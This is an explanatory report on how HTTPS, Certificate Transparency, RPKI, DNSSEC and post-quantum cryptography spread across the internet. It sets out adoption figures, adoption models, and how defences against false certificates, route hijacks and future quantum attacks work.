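In 2015, HTTPS carried 30–45% of Chrome navigations, depending on the operating system. The range rose to 72–95% in 2019 and 95–99% around 2020, although Linux was still at 84% in 2025. Firefox had its first day with half of page loads encrypted in October 2016, but Slashdot's *Firefox Users Reach HTTPS Encryption Milestone* notes that the count covered only a small group, mainly people testing pre-release versions. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, provides firmer evidence that most desktop browsing in both browsers used HTTPS by February 2017, by every measure in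 the study. Chrome users on Android phones still spent more time on unencrypted pages. HTTPS therefore reached half of page loads in 2016 or 2017, and nine tenths in 2019 or 2020 on most systems.

Fitting the logistic curve with no plateau to Chrome's figures from 2015 to 2020 gives a growth rate k of between 0.8 and 1 a year, compared with about 0.6 for IPv6 in its fastest years. In early 2017, Felt and colleagues predicted that desktop browsing would be largely HTTPS within two years, and they were about right. They were extrapolating from the steep middle of the curve, whereas a forecast made in 2005 would have had almost no trend to extrapolate.

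The share of web visits using HTTPS rose long before the share of websites using it, because a few popular sites receive most visits. In February 2017, when most desktop browsing used HTTPS, only 40% of nearly a million ranked sites supported it, and only 10% used it by default. Among a hundred top sites outside Google, 44% used it by default, up from 24% a year earlier.

The share of page loads that are encrypted depends on how people browse. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so one of ten page loads is encrypted. The other uses the back button to return to Google between results, so half of the page loads are encrypted.

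### Why Firefox's figure is lower

The encrypted share of Firefox traffic worldwide has stayed at around 80% for years, according to ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt. In the United States it is close to 95%. ISRG thinks a good part of the remaining unencrypted traffic probably comes from intranets, organisations' private sites for their own staff.

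Chrome's data partly support this explanation. Excluding private sites, which for Chrome also include the settings pages of home routers, raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux, from 95% to 98% on Windows, and to over 99% on Android and Mac. But the rise on Windows is only three percentage points, so private sites could explain all of Firefox's shortfall only if Firefox users visited them about as often as Chrome's Linux users do.

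Chrome's range is also across operating systems, and its Android figure covers a huge number of phones, while Firefox's 80% is a single average across all countries. In February 2017, HTTPS carried 67% of page loads for the median Firefox user in the United States, but 37% in Japan and 33% in South Korea. If similar differences persist, they would explain why the worldwide figure is so far below the American one. ISRG says it knows little about the rest of the unencrypted traffic and would like researchers to study it.

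### Certificates before 2015

Until 2015, a site owner who wanted HTTPS usually had to buy a certificate. The five largest certificate authorities (CAs) charged an average of $178 a year for one domain and $766 for a certificate covering all its subdomains. The owner also had to generate keys, prove control of the domain, wait for the CA (sometimes for days) and configure the server. In usability studies, installing a certificate often took administrators over an hour, even when the CA issued it immediately. They had to repeat the process when the certificate expired, and about 20% of certificates lapsed before being renewed. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured. About 13% were set up so badly that some visitors couldn't reach the site.

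The price of certificates alone doesn't explain the delay. StartCom, a certificate authority, offered free certificates for non-commercial use from 2011, although it charged to cancel them. Four years later, HTTPS still carried a minority of page loads. Many hosting firms, which run websites for customers, sold HTTPS as a premium extra, a practice Helme complained about in *The encrypted web is coming*. Customers with no technical knowledge often had no other way to get it.

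### Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt grew out of two projects, one at Mozilla and one led from the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The projects merged in May 2013, and the service opened to the public in December 2015. Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025) gives the original aim as getting the web close to 100% HTTPS in about five years. The founders wanted to "avoid IPv6/DNSSEC timelines". DNSSEC, a security extension for domain names, has spread slowly.

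A new CA normally has to wait until browser makers add it to their lists and users install the update. Let's Encrypt avoided the delay because IdenTrust, an established CA, used its own signature to vouch for Let's Encrypt's certificates. The major browsers and operating systems did not all trust Let's Encrypt directly until August 2018, so without IdenTrust it might have been delayed by almost three years.

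Its other innovation was ACME, a protocol that lets a web server get a certificate without human help. A program on the server creates an account with the CA and requests a certificate for a site such as example.com. The CA replies with a challenge, usually to put a file containing a random code at a particular address on the site. The program does so, and the CA fetches the file. Only someone who controls the site should be able to pass this test. The program then sends the public key for the certificate, and the CA signs and returns the certificate. It lasts only 90 days, so the program repeats the process before it expires. The short lifetime was meant to encourage automation, since few people would want to renew by hand every quarter.

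Let's Encrypt can afford to give certificates away because it issues them automatically. Its staff can't issue one by hand. In 2025 the service had twelve engineers and cost about $4.5 million to run for some 500 million domains, or less than one cent per domain.

It also let hosting firms turn on HTTPS for customers who had never asked for it. By 2019, about 200 firms had built Let's Encrypt into their services. Large firms that automatically gave every customer a certificate accounted for 34% of all the names in Let's Encrypt certificates, and one company, Unified Layer, hosted 27%.

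### Pressure from browsers and public alarm

Browser makers meanwhile made HTTP less attractive. From April 2016, Chrome gave a user's location only to pages loaded over HTTPS. Chrome and Firefox also reserved service workers, a feature that lets a site work offline, for HTTPS. In early 2017, both browsers began warning about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 Chrome started marking every HTTP page "Not secure". Google's search engine had been giving HTTPS sites a slight advantage in its rankings since August 2014.

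Two events had already drawn attention to the danger of unencrypted pages. In October 2010, a programmer released Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on that let anyone on an open Wi-Fi network take over the accounts of people nearby with a couple of clicks. Sites such as Facebook and Twitter encrypted the login page but not the pages after it, so each later request exposed the cookie that identified the user. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures began to show how much internet traffic American and British intelligence agencies were collecting.

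The release of the Firesheep add-on in October 2010 is the clearest date for when the threat became widely available. HTTPS had existed for about fifteen years by then, but it took another six or seven to reach half of page loads. The sites most exposed to Firesheep switched sooner. Twitter made HTTPS its default in February 2012, sixteen months after the add-on came out.

### How much each cause contributed

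Let's Encrypt probably increased the number of encrypted sites much more than the number of encrypted visits. By January 2019 it had more valid certificates than all other CAs combined, yet they protected only 3.6% of the new secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Of 94,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019 and then used Let's Encrypt, 75% had previously had a certificate from another CA, so they weren't new to HTTPS. Most of the growth in encrypted page loads must therefore have come from popular sites that got their certificates from other CAs.

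The growth also began too early for Let's Encrypt to have started it. Felt and colleagues show HTTPS use rising in Chrome from July 2014, when their record begins. They also show its share of web traffic on one Japanese network roughly doubling between January 2014 and January 2017. Josh Aas, who runs Let's Encrypt, told Threatpost it was no coincidence that adoption "exploded" in the month Let's Encrypt launched, though he shared the credit with others. At most, the timing suggests that Let's Encrypt sped up adoption, since it was already growing.

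Felt and colleagues attribute HTTPS adoption by top sites to public demand and the features that browsers reserved for HTTPS, and adoption by smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace. This fits the other evidence, although it is their judgement and several of them worked for browser makers. They say the search advantage encouraged adoption "in theory" but don't estimate its effect. The password warnings came after HTTPS had reached about half of page loads, so they can explain little of the earlier growth, except where sites acted on advance notice.

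The effect of Snowden's disclosures is harder to isolate. Felt and colleagues say that industry-wide efforts to promote HTTPS arose after surveillance and tampering became public knowledge. But Gmail made HTTPS its default in January 2010, before even Firesheep. The teams behind Let's Encrypt merged a month before the first Snowden story, so the disclosures didn't prompt that project, though they may have brought it sponsors and users.

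The causes also reinforced each other. Browser makers could hardly have warned users about every unencrypted site while a certificate cost $178 and took an afternoon's work. Once certificates were free and automatic, the warnings gave owners of small sites a reason to get one.

### The last few per cent

Since about 2020, progress towards HTTPS in Chrome has largely stopped. Private sites account for the largest share of the remaining unencrypted connections. They are harder to encrypt because a certificate authority (CA) can't issue a certificate for an address like 192.168.0.1, which millions of home routers use and nobody owns. SIDN's *Browser-side HTTPS support now almost complete* reports the EFF's explanation for the public web, which includes old and neglected servers and operators who see no need for encryption. Google found that many of the companies responsible for the most HTTP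 visits used HTTP only to redirect people to an HTTPS page. This wasn't especially hard to fix, but nobody had paid attention to it.

The remaining unencrypted visits matter because an attacker needs only one. If 2% of a person's page visits are unencrypted and they open 50 pages a day, they make one unencrypted visit a day on average. An attacker on the same network can wait for that visit and replace the response. This is close to the weakest-link case, in which 98% coverage gives much less than 98% of the protection. Redirects are particularly dangerous because the browser shows the HTTP address for a fraction of a second, if at all, and then displays a reassuring HTTPS page.

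Browsers can reduce the number of these visits by trying HTTPS first and falling back to HTTP if that fails. Firefox adopted this approach in 2025, after years of fixing sites that sent the browser back and forth endlessly, according to Attack & Defense's *https first in firefox 136* (2025). It helps against passive eavesdroppers, but an active attacker can block the HTTPS attempt and force the fallback.

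Chrome closes this gap by asking the user before it falls back. Google introduced the setting as an option in 2022, and in October 2025 it announced that Chrome 154 would turn it on for everyone a year later. Thompson and colleagues argued that the plateau meant the risk would otherwise persist indefinitely, and that HTTPS was now common enough for warnings to be rare. To keep them rare, Chrome exempts private sites and doesn't warn again about a site the user visits regularly.

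*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on 21 October 2026 that the warning had shipped on schedule and was on by default for all users. It explains that the old "Not secure" label was too weak because people overlook it and it appears only after data has been exposed. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports early results in which nearly 95% of desktop users see no warnings in a given week and under 1% see three or more. The rates are even lower on phones. The warnings are therefore rare enough to be tolerable, but these figures don't measure whether people heed them or whether the remaining sites are switching. So far, Chrome is the only browser that warns all its users by default.

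### False certificates and public logs

HTTPS is only as trustworthy as the certificate authorities (CAs), and browsers normally accept a certificate for any website from any CA they trust. In July 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, issued a false certificate for Google's domains. Somebody then used it to intercept the connections of people in Iran, whose browsers mostly showed no warning. Chrome, however, had a built-in list of the keys Google really used, so it rejected the certificate. The interception was discovered about seven weeks later, after an Iranian user asked about Chrome's error on a help forum. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks.

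Certificate Transparency was designed to make such discoveries routine. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works. Before issuing a certificate, the CA usually sends it to several public logs. Each log replies with a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate, and the CA includes the timestamps in the final version. A browser that enforces the system rejects certificates without them. Google or any other site owner can then search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested, have them cancelled and press browser makers to act against the CA.

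The logs are structured to make tampering visible. A log computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one fingerprint is left at the top. Altering or deleting an old entry would change the top fingerprint, which outsiders can compare over time. Proving that a certificate is in the log takes only the fingerprints along one path to the top, about 30 for a log of a billion certificates. In 2018 Chrome also required timestamps from at least two logs, one run by Google and one by somebody else, so an attacker would have had to corrupt both to hide a certificate.

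These measures make a false certificate public, so the victim can discover it in hours if somebody is watching, but they don't stop a certificate authority from issuing one.

### How Chrome made logging compulsory

When the standard came out in 2013, the logs held few certificates, mostly from Google and GoDaddy, according to *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018). Google then made logging compulsory in stages. In January 2015, Chrome stopped displaying the company name beside the web address for "extended validation" certificates, an expensive type, unless they met its logging rules. Google had announced this sixteen months earlier, but most CAs waited until the final month to comply. In 2016, Chrome extended the requirement to new certificates from Symantec, a large CA that had issued some certificates improperly. In late July 2018, Chrome began blocking sites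 that used unlogged certificates issued after 30 April that year.

By February 2018, 63% of Chrome's HTTPS connections already met its logging rules, though only 15% had to. Much of the difference came from a few companies that logged more than the rules required. Cloudflare logged every certificate it served and accounted for 42% of the compliant sites among the 10,000 most popular. In early September, a few weeks after the final stage began, the rules covered 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied. The share covered would keep growing as older certificates expired. No publicly trusted certificate could then last much longer than three years, so by about mid-2021 every one that Chrome accepted had to be logged.

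The spread of defences against false certificates depended heavily on who had to act. Public key pinning, a rival to Certificate Transparency, let each site tell browsers which keys to accept for it. This could stop an attack outright, but every site owner had to configure it, and a mistake could lock visitors out. In February 2017 about 0.5% of the million ranked sites used it, and Google later removed it from Chrome. Certificate Transparency was implemented by a few dozen CAs, without most site owners noticing.

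Google took a risk by going first. When a site failed the logging check, users clicked through the warning 48% of the time, compared with 28% for certificate errors in general. Some switched to another browser, which would have left them exposed in a real attack. Firefox's developers had an experimental version, but it slowed the browser, and they had kept it switched off for more than a year. Stark and colleagues doubt that the system would have spread so widely without Google and Cloudflare behind it. Google is now using the same power to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption. Its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that on 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting CAs that use one common type of key.

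Neither encryption nor logging stops an attacker from obtaining a genuine certificate for somebody else's site. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a site by fetching a file from it over a connection that isn't yet secure. An attacker who can redirect internet traffic, or falsify the answer to a domain name lookup, can therefore pass the check. The certificate will appear in the logs, but browsers will accept it until the owner notices. By 2019 Let's Encrypt was experimenting with checking each site from several places on the internet at once, which makes the attack harder. Aas and colleagues concede that there may be no easy solution.

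## Securing internet routes and domain names: RPKI and DNSSEC

An attacker can get a genuine certificate for somebody else's website by redirecting internet traffic or falsifying a domain name lookup. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) protects the routes that traffic follows, and the Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) protect the answers to lookups.

Both defences rely on some organisations to publish signed information and others, usually different ones, to check it. Neither step protects anyone without the other. By mid-2026, about two thirds of internet routes had a signed RPKI authorisation, but only about a quarter of users were on networks that enforced them. With DNSSEC, checking is more widespread than signing. About 36% of users rely on systems that check signatures, but only 7% of domain names are properly signed.

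### How a route hijack works

The internet consists of nearly 79,000 networks, run separately by internet providers, companies, universities and others. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and they pass the announcement on, which creates routes to every block. If two routes cover the same address, a router follows the one for the smaller block. BGP doesn't check whether a network has any right to the addresses it announces, so a network can attract somebody else's traffic by announcing their addresses, which is called a route hijack.

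Hijacks can be accidental or criminal. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a small block of YouTube's addresses. Its provider passed the route on to the rest of the world, and many users could not reach YouTube for about two hours. In April 2018, thieves hijacked addresses belonging to Amazon's domain name service and answered lookups for MyEtherWallet, a cryptocurrency site, with the address of a fake copy. Browsers warned that the copy's certificate was invalid, but some visitors clicked through, and the thieves took about $150,000.

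### Signing and filtering routes

With RPKI, an address holder publishes a signed file called a route origin authorisation (ROA). It names a block of addresses, the network allowed to announce it, and the smallest piece that the network may announce separately. The regional registries that allocate addresses certify the holders' keys. Other networks download the authorisations and compare them with the routes they receive.

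Suppose a university authorises network 100 to announce its block of 1,024 addresses, but nothing smaller. If network 100 announces the whole block, the route is valid. If network 200 announces the block, or anybody announces a quarter of it, the route is invalid. If the university had published no authorisation, every route to its addresses would be "not found". Networks that filter routes reject the invalid ones and accept the rest.

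The IETF published the RPKI architecture in 2012. In 2018, authorisations covered only about a tenth of IPv4 routes. The share passed half on 1 May 2024, according to *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024). That rise implies a growth rate k of about 0.4 a year. On 20 June 2026, the share was 66.6%, according to APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026).

China accounts for much of the recent rise in coverage. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that coverage of Chinese routes rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, as the national registry published authorisations for the country's big carriers. One file covers almost 20,000 combinations of network and address block. Worldwide, the number of covered IPv4 routes grew by about 330 a day between APNIC's November 2025 and February 2026 reports, then by about 720 a day until June.

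Filtering has spread more slowly. APNIC Labs (2024) measures it with online advertisements that make about ten million devices a day try to fetch something from an address whose only route is deliberately invalid. A device that can't fetch it is behind a filter, although not necessarily its own provider's. About 10% of users were behind filters in early 2021, and 26.6% in February 2026, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). That is a growth rate of about 0.24 a year. If it continued with no plateau, filtering would protect half of users in 2030 and nine tenths in about 2039. Filtering now protects 61.3% of users in the area served by the North American registry and 13.2% in the Asia-Pacific.

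### Signing and validating names

To find a website's address, a browser asks a resolver, a server that usually belongs to the user's internet provider. The resolver gets the answer from the domain name system (DNS) and saves a copy for the next person who asks. In 1990 a researcher reported that an attacker could plant a false answer among the saved copies and send everyone who used the resolver to the wrong server.

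DNSSEC lets the resolver check answers by following a chain of signatures. The resolver starts with a key it already has, for the root of the naming system. To look up www.example.com, it uses the root's key to verify the key for .com, uses that to verify the key for example.com, and uses that to verify the address. Signed records at each level also show whether the level below has a key, so an attacker can't strip the signatures from a signed domain and pass it off as unsigned.

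The first DNSSEC standard came out in January 1997, and almost nobody used it. A workable version followed in 2005. In July 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky revealed a much faster way of planting false answers in DNS resolvers, and software makers responded with a patch that made them harder to forge. Each resolver's operator could install the patch and benefit immediately without waiting for anyone else, so operators could put off DNSSEC, much as NAT let providers put off IPv6.

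Operators signed the DNS root zone with DNSSEC in July 2010. A survey late that year found that the number of signed domains had grown by 340%, but in Route Fifty's *It could be 'make or break' time for DNS security* (2011), an executive at the company behind the survey called the total "no more than a rounding error".

Most of the top of the domain name system is now signed with DNSSEC, but few of the names below it are. *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* (Lewis, 2024) cites estimates of over 90% for the root, top-level domains and similar infrastructure, and under 10% for the names below them. CircleID put validation at 36% and secure delegation at 7% in 2025. A domain is securely delegated when it is signed and the level above it confirms its key. Adoption also varies widely by country. According to SIDN's *None of the biggest internet services are DNSSEC-enabled*, 62% of names under the Dutch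 domain .nl were signed, compared with about 5% under .com.

Validation is higher because a few organisations decide whether to validate for millions of people. Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers both do. SIDN's *Half of all Dutch internet users now have DNSSEC-validating resolvers* describes how the Dutch provider KPN switched validation on for 30–40% of the country's internet users at once.

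DNSSEC protects a lookup only when the domain is signed and the resolver validates. In APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), Geoff Huston estimated that both happened about 1% of the time, since signed names accounted for 3.2% of queries to Cloudflare's resolver and a third of users had validating resolvers. The share of queries for signed names has since risen to 10.36%, according to provisional September 2026 figures in TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026*. Huston's method would now give nearly 4%, but the same figures show that only 0.54% of queries were validated end to end.

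### Getting past the early stage

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, modelled why such defences struggle to attract their first users. User i has a fixed cost cᵢ of adopting and receives a benefit bᵢ(A), which depends on the set A of users who have adopted and never falls as others join. Users can see who has adopted and can adopt instantly, so they wait until the benefit exceeds the cost. Adoption spreads by itself only if users can join in some order where each one's benefit exceeds its cost when it joins. If the first adopter would always lose, nobody adopts, even when everyone would be better off if all did.

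For a simple version, they assume that all users benefit equally and that the benefit rises quickly at first and then more slowly:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

Here x is the adoption share and M is the benefit when everyone has adopted. If M is 5 and the cost of adoption is 2, the benefit exceeds the cost once x passes (e² − 1)/(e⁵ − 1), or about 4%. Someone has to get the first 4% of users to adopt, and then the rest will follow.

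Defences that verify who sent a message face a harder version of the problem. When an unsigned message arrives, the recipient can't tell whether it is forged or comes from an honest sender who hasn't adopted signing. Accepting it makes the defence useless, because a forger can leave out the signature, but rejecting it cuts the recipient off from everyone who hasn't adopted signing. In the same example, suppose being cut off from everybody is a loss of 4, and being cut off from only some people is a proportionately smaller loss. The tipping point then rises from 4% to about 45%.

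Ozment and Schechter point out that DNSSEC avoids this extra burden because the resolver can check a signed statement from the level above to see which domains should have signatures. RPKI avoids it too, by distinguishing "invalid" routes from those "not found". A network can start filtering while most routes are still unsigned and lose only the ones that contradict an authorisation.

They list six ways to reach the tipping point. A government can require all users to adopt the defence, or only some. Designers can bundle it with something immediately useful, or make it worthwhile within a single organisation. A group can agree to adopt it together, or someone can subsidise it. SSH, a secure way to log in to remote computers, spread easily because a company got nearly the full benefit from using it internally. Card companies required online shops to use HTTPS, but by 2006 this hadn't pushed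 adoption past the tipping point for other sites.

Ozment and Schechter expected US government requirements, subsidised software and bundled uses to together bring widespread adoption of DNSSEC "by those who would benefit from it", though they didn't say how soon. Almost twenty years later, 7% of domains were signed, so either the forecast was wrong or few domain owners thought they would benefit.

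### Why RPKI sped up and DNSSEC signing did not

The most likely reason for RPKI's faster growth is that large carriers began to filter. AT&T started rejecting invalid routes from other networks in February 2019, and NTT, another of the world's largest carriers, followed in March 2020. From then on, an address holder who published an authorisation was immediately protected by networks it had no dealings with. In Ozment and Schechter's terms, the carriers supplied the early benefit that had been missing. Nobody has isolated the carriers' effect, and the theft in 2018 and campaigns by network operators' groups probably helped too.

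Publishing is also easy, because the holder fills in a form on the registry's website and changes nothing on its routers. APNIC explains the gap between signing and filtering similarly, saying that operators see little risk in signing but fear that filtering will drop legitimate traffic.

An intruder can use RPKI to cause an outage, as happened to Orange España in January 2024. The intruder logged in to the company's registry account with the password "ripeadmin" and changed its RPKI authorisations. Other networks then rejected many of the company's routes, which caused the outage. Kentik (2025) notes that this was possible only because so many networks were rejecting routes that fail RPKI checks.

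The owner of a signed domain has to keep managing keys, renewing signatures and updating the parent domain's records, and a mistake makes the domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver validates signatures. This work brings a benefit that doesn't show in browsers. A browser usually gets no indication of whether the resolver checked the signatures, so it relies on HTTPS to confirm that it has reached the right server. HTTPS is a weaker substitute for RPKI than for DNSSEC, because a browser that rejects a hijacker's server still can't reach the real site.

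Domain owners have signed their domains with DNSSEC in large numbers where somebody else did the work or paid for it. The Dutch registry, for instance, gave companies that sell .nl names a discount for each name they signed.

### Stronger route security in partial deployment

RPKI checks only which network a route claims to end at. A hijacker can still pretend to be directly connected to the authorised network, and the false route will count as valid. Path validation, in protocols such as BGPSEC, closes this gap by having every network along the route sign it. But this works only if every network on the route has adopted the protocol, so adopters must keep accepting unsigned routes or lose contact with everyone else.

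In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) simulated how much protection this would add. Their September 2012 map covered 39,056 networks and the commercial relationship between each pair of neighbours. In each run, one network attacked another by claiming a direct link to it. The other networks followed the usual commercial rules, preferring routes through paying customers, then through partners who exchange traffic for free, then through providers they pay. They chose the shortest of equally preferred routes. The researchers measured security as the share of networks that still chose a genuine route, averaged over all attackers and victims.

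With RPKI fully deployed and no path validation, that share was already at least 60%. The attacker has to add the victim to the end of its false route, which makes that route one step longer, so many networks prefer the real one.

The possible improvement depends on how highly networks rank security:

| Rank of security in choosing a route | Operators who would choose it | Highest possible share on genuine routes | Maximum gain over RPKI |
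|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | about 100% | about 40 points |
| Second, after cost | 20% | 89% | 29 points |
| Third, after cost and length | 41% | 75% | 15 points |

The second column comes from a survey of 100 operators, and those not counted in it didn't answer the question. The maximum gains are upper limits for any set of adopters, and realistic sets gain much less. When the 13 largest carriers and their smallest customers adopted (about 20% of all networks), the adopters gained less than 0.2 points on average unless networks put security first when choosing routes.

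The reason is the downgrade attack. In one example, a web-hosting company has a signed route to a large carrier, which it pays for service. An attacker falsely claims to have a direct link to the carrier, and this false route reaches the company through a partner that charges nothing. The company ranks cost above security, so it switches from the signed route to the false one.

The simulation assumes that all networks rank security the same way, that one attacker uses one trick, and that tiny and huge networks count equally. Lychev and colleagues repeated it with over 550,000 extra links and with other commercial rules, and the overall pattern held. The simulation also assumes that RPKI is complete, which is the assumption furthest from reality. As long as a third of routes lack authorisations and most users aren't behind filters, finishing RPKI would probably add more security than starting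 on path validation.

Engineers are now working on a lighter method called ASPA, in which each network publishes a signed list of its providers. Other networks can then reject a route that contradicts the list instead of ranking it lower, so the 2013 results may not apply to ASPA. About 0.5% of networks had adopted ASPA in early 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026), and 2.54% had by late July, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*.

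### Protection through a few large networks

Filtering works much better than path validation when only some networks do it, because a network that rejects a route also stops passing it on. This protects everyone who depends on that network, without their having to do anything. The ISP Column (2020) counted some 58,000 IPv4 networks at the edge of the internet and 11,000 that carry traffic for others. If those 11,000 reject a bad route, it disappears from almost the whole internet, apart from direct links between neighbours.

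Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely spread to more than a third of the internet, because so many major networks reject them. Tests of 21,827 networks since May 2025 have found that 2,942 are fully protected, but only 1,127 of those do their own filtering.

In *Beyond the Next Hop*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) sent 169.5 million probes from 1,811 networks between April and July 2026 to trace where traffic goes when an invalid route exists. Where there was a legitimate alternative route, fewer than 10% of probes went only towards the unauthorised network, compared with about a quarter where there was none. The study covers only IPv6, and many invalid routes are honest mistakes, so these figures don't measure how often deliberate hijacks succeed.

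Relying on other networks to filter also carries a risk. Suppose a hijacker announces a small piece of a bank's address block. A network that filters rejects the false route and sends traffic for the bank along the genuine route for the whole block. But if its provider doesn't filter, the provider follows the route for the smaller piece and delivers the traffic to the hijacker. In *Where Did My Packet Go?*, van Hove warns that filtering doesn't guarantee where a network's own traffic ends up. The coverage RPKI needs is therefore better described as "nearly all large carriers" than as a percentage of networks.

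### Is DNSSEC worth completing?

Huston thinks DNSSEC in its present form is "just not going anywhere". Signatures make DNS answers larger and slower, and the many parties who would have to do the extra work get little of the benefit. With HTTPS, the website and browser that do the extra work are also the ones it protects. The most heavily used names, including those of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, are unsigned. In a comment on the article, Dave Taylor adds that criminals do just as well with or without DNSSEC, so there is little reason to install it.

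DANE, a 2012 standard, would have given DNSSEC a bigger role. Websites would have published their encryption keys in signed DNS records, so browsers would no longer have needed certificate authorities. Huston suggests that DANE might have replaced the certificate system in the mid-1990s, but that the system was too entrenched by the time DANE was ready. Huston still wants secure domain names, but with a simpler and faster design.

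Lewis, who helped design DNSSEC, accepts the economic argument but puts more blame on the design. In the 1990s nobody trusted servers to hold private keys, so the designers had every answer signed in advance, which made it complicated to prove that a name doesn't exist. They also gave each domain two kinds of key, which doubled the work of managing keys. Lewis wants engineers to treat low adoption as criticism of the protocol and to find out why informed operators refuse it, instead of calling for more education.

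Others defend DNSSEC as it is. One of Huston's readers points to European countries where it works without trouble, with most names signed and most users' resolvers validating them. Another argues that Huston focuses too narrowly on website addresses, since DNS records also help authenticate email and prove who controls a domain. Williams (2025) similarly objects in *Against against DNS* that Huston addresses only the cost of deployment.

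Since March 2026, certificate authorities have had to check a domain's DNSSEC signatures, if it has any, before issuing a certificate. This strengthens the argument for signing, because an owner who signs can now stop an attacker from obtaining a certificate by falsifying a DNS lookup, whichever resolvers the site's visitors use. Only a few dozen certificate authorities need to check the signatures, so the owner no longer has to wait for thousands of internet providers to do so. An attacker who hijacks the route to the site's server can still pass the check for control of the domain, and preventing that depends on RPKI.

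## Replacing encryption before it can be broken

HTTPS, RPKI and DNSSEC depend on a few mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, but nobody has built one yet. Engineers began work on a replacement, post-quantum cryptography, long before they expected to need it. By April 2026 it protected most human traffic to Cloudflare against eavesdroppers. Work on replacing digital signatures, which prove who is at the other end of a connection, is years behind.

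In December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Exploiting them may not require a quantum computer, so the old encryption could fail earlier than even the most urgent migration plans allowed for.

### What a quantum computer would break

To start a secure web connection, the browser and server agree on a secret key through a key exchange, and the server proves its identity with a signature. They then encrypt the data with a cipher that quantum computers would weaken only modestly. The key exchange and signature are much more vulnerable because they use public-key cryptography, which fails if somebody can calculate a private key from the matching public one.

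Most public-key cryptography uses either RSA or elliptic curves. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. With elliptic curves, the private key is a number, and the public key is the result of adding a point on a curve to itself that many times. The most common curves, P-256 and Curve25519, use numbers of about 256 bits. The best published attack on them with an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps, far more than anyone can carry out.

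In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems by finding how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15, for example, an attacker takes successive powers of 7 and keeps only the remainder after dividing each by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, then repeat, so the period is 4. The power halfway through the period, 7², has remainder 4, and the numbers on either side of that remainder, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. With larger numbers, these neighbours often share a factor with the target, which is just as useful. If they don't, the attacker starts again from another number.

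Finding the period is the hard part. For a real RSA key, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer can combine all the powers in a single state and make the wrong answers cancel out. A similar method recovers the secret number behind an elliptic-curve key.

### What replaces it

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly with a quantum computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for post-quantum algorithms in 2016 and published the first standards for them in August 2024. They include ML-KEM, for key exchange, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures.

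School algebra is enough to explain the idea behind both. Someone picks a few hundred secret numbers and publishes many equations that mix them together. Anyone could find the numbers by elimination if the equations were exact, so the publisher changes each answer by a small random amount. Elimination then fails because each step combines equations, and their errors add up until they swamp the answer. Someone who already knows the secret numbers can calculate the exact answers and see that the published ones differ only by small errors.

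Mathematicians treat this as a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep their keys short by generating their equations from a compact repeating pattern, which makes the lattice "structured".

Lattice methods have had less scrutiny than RSA, so engineers usually combine them with an older method. The common choice on the web, X25519MLKEM768, performs one key exchange on Curve25519 and another with ML-KEM. It mixes the two results into one key, so an eavesdropper has to break both exchanges.

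### Why recorded traffic is already at risk

An attacker can copy encrypted traffic today, store it, and decrypt it once a machine exists that can break the encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own secrets, says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. The migration to new key exchange methods therefore has to finish well before such a machine exists.

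The cryptographer Michele Mosca put this as an inequality. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the years the migration will take, and Z the years until somebody can break the old encryption. Data is exposed if

X + Y > Z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, its migration to new encryption will take 5 years, and its current encryption will be broken in 8 years. Since 10 + 5 is more than 8, the hospital is too late to protect all its records. A record it sends in year 5, just before the migration ends, must stay secret until year 15, but an attacker who copied it can read it from year 8. A record it sends today must stay secret until year 10, so it will become readable two years too early. Even if the hospital migrated overnight, records it sent during the past two years could still be exposed too early, because attackers may already have copied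 them.

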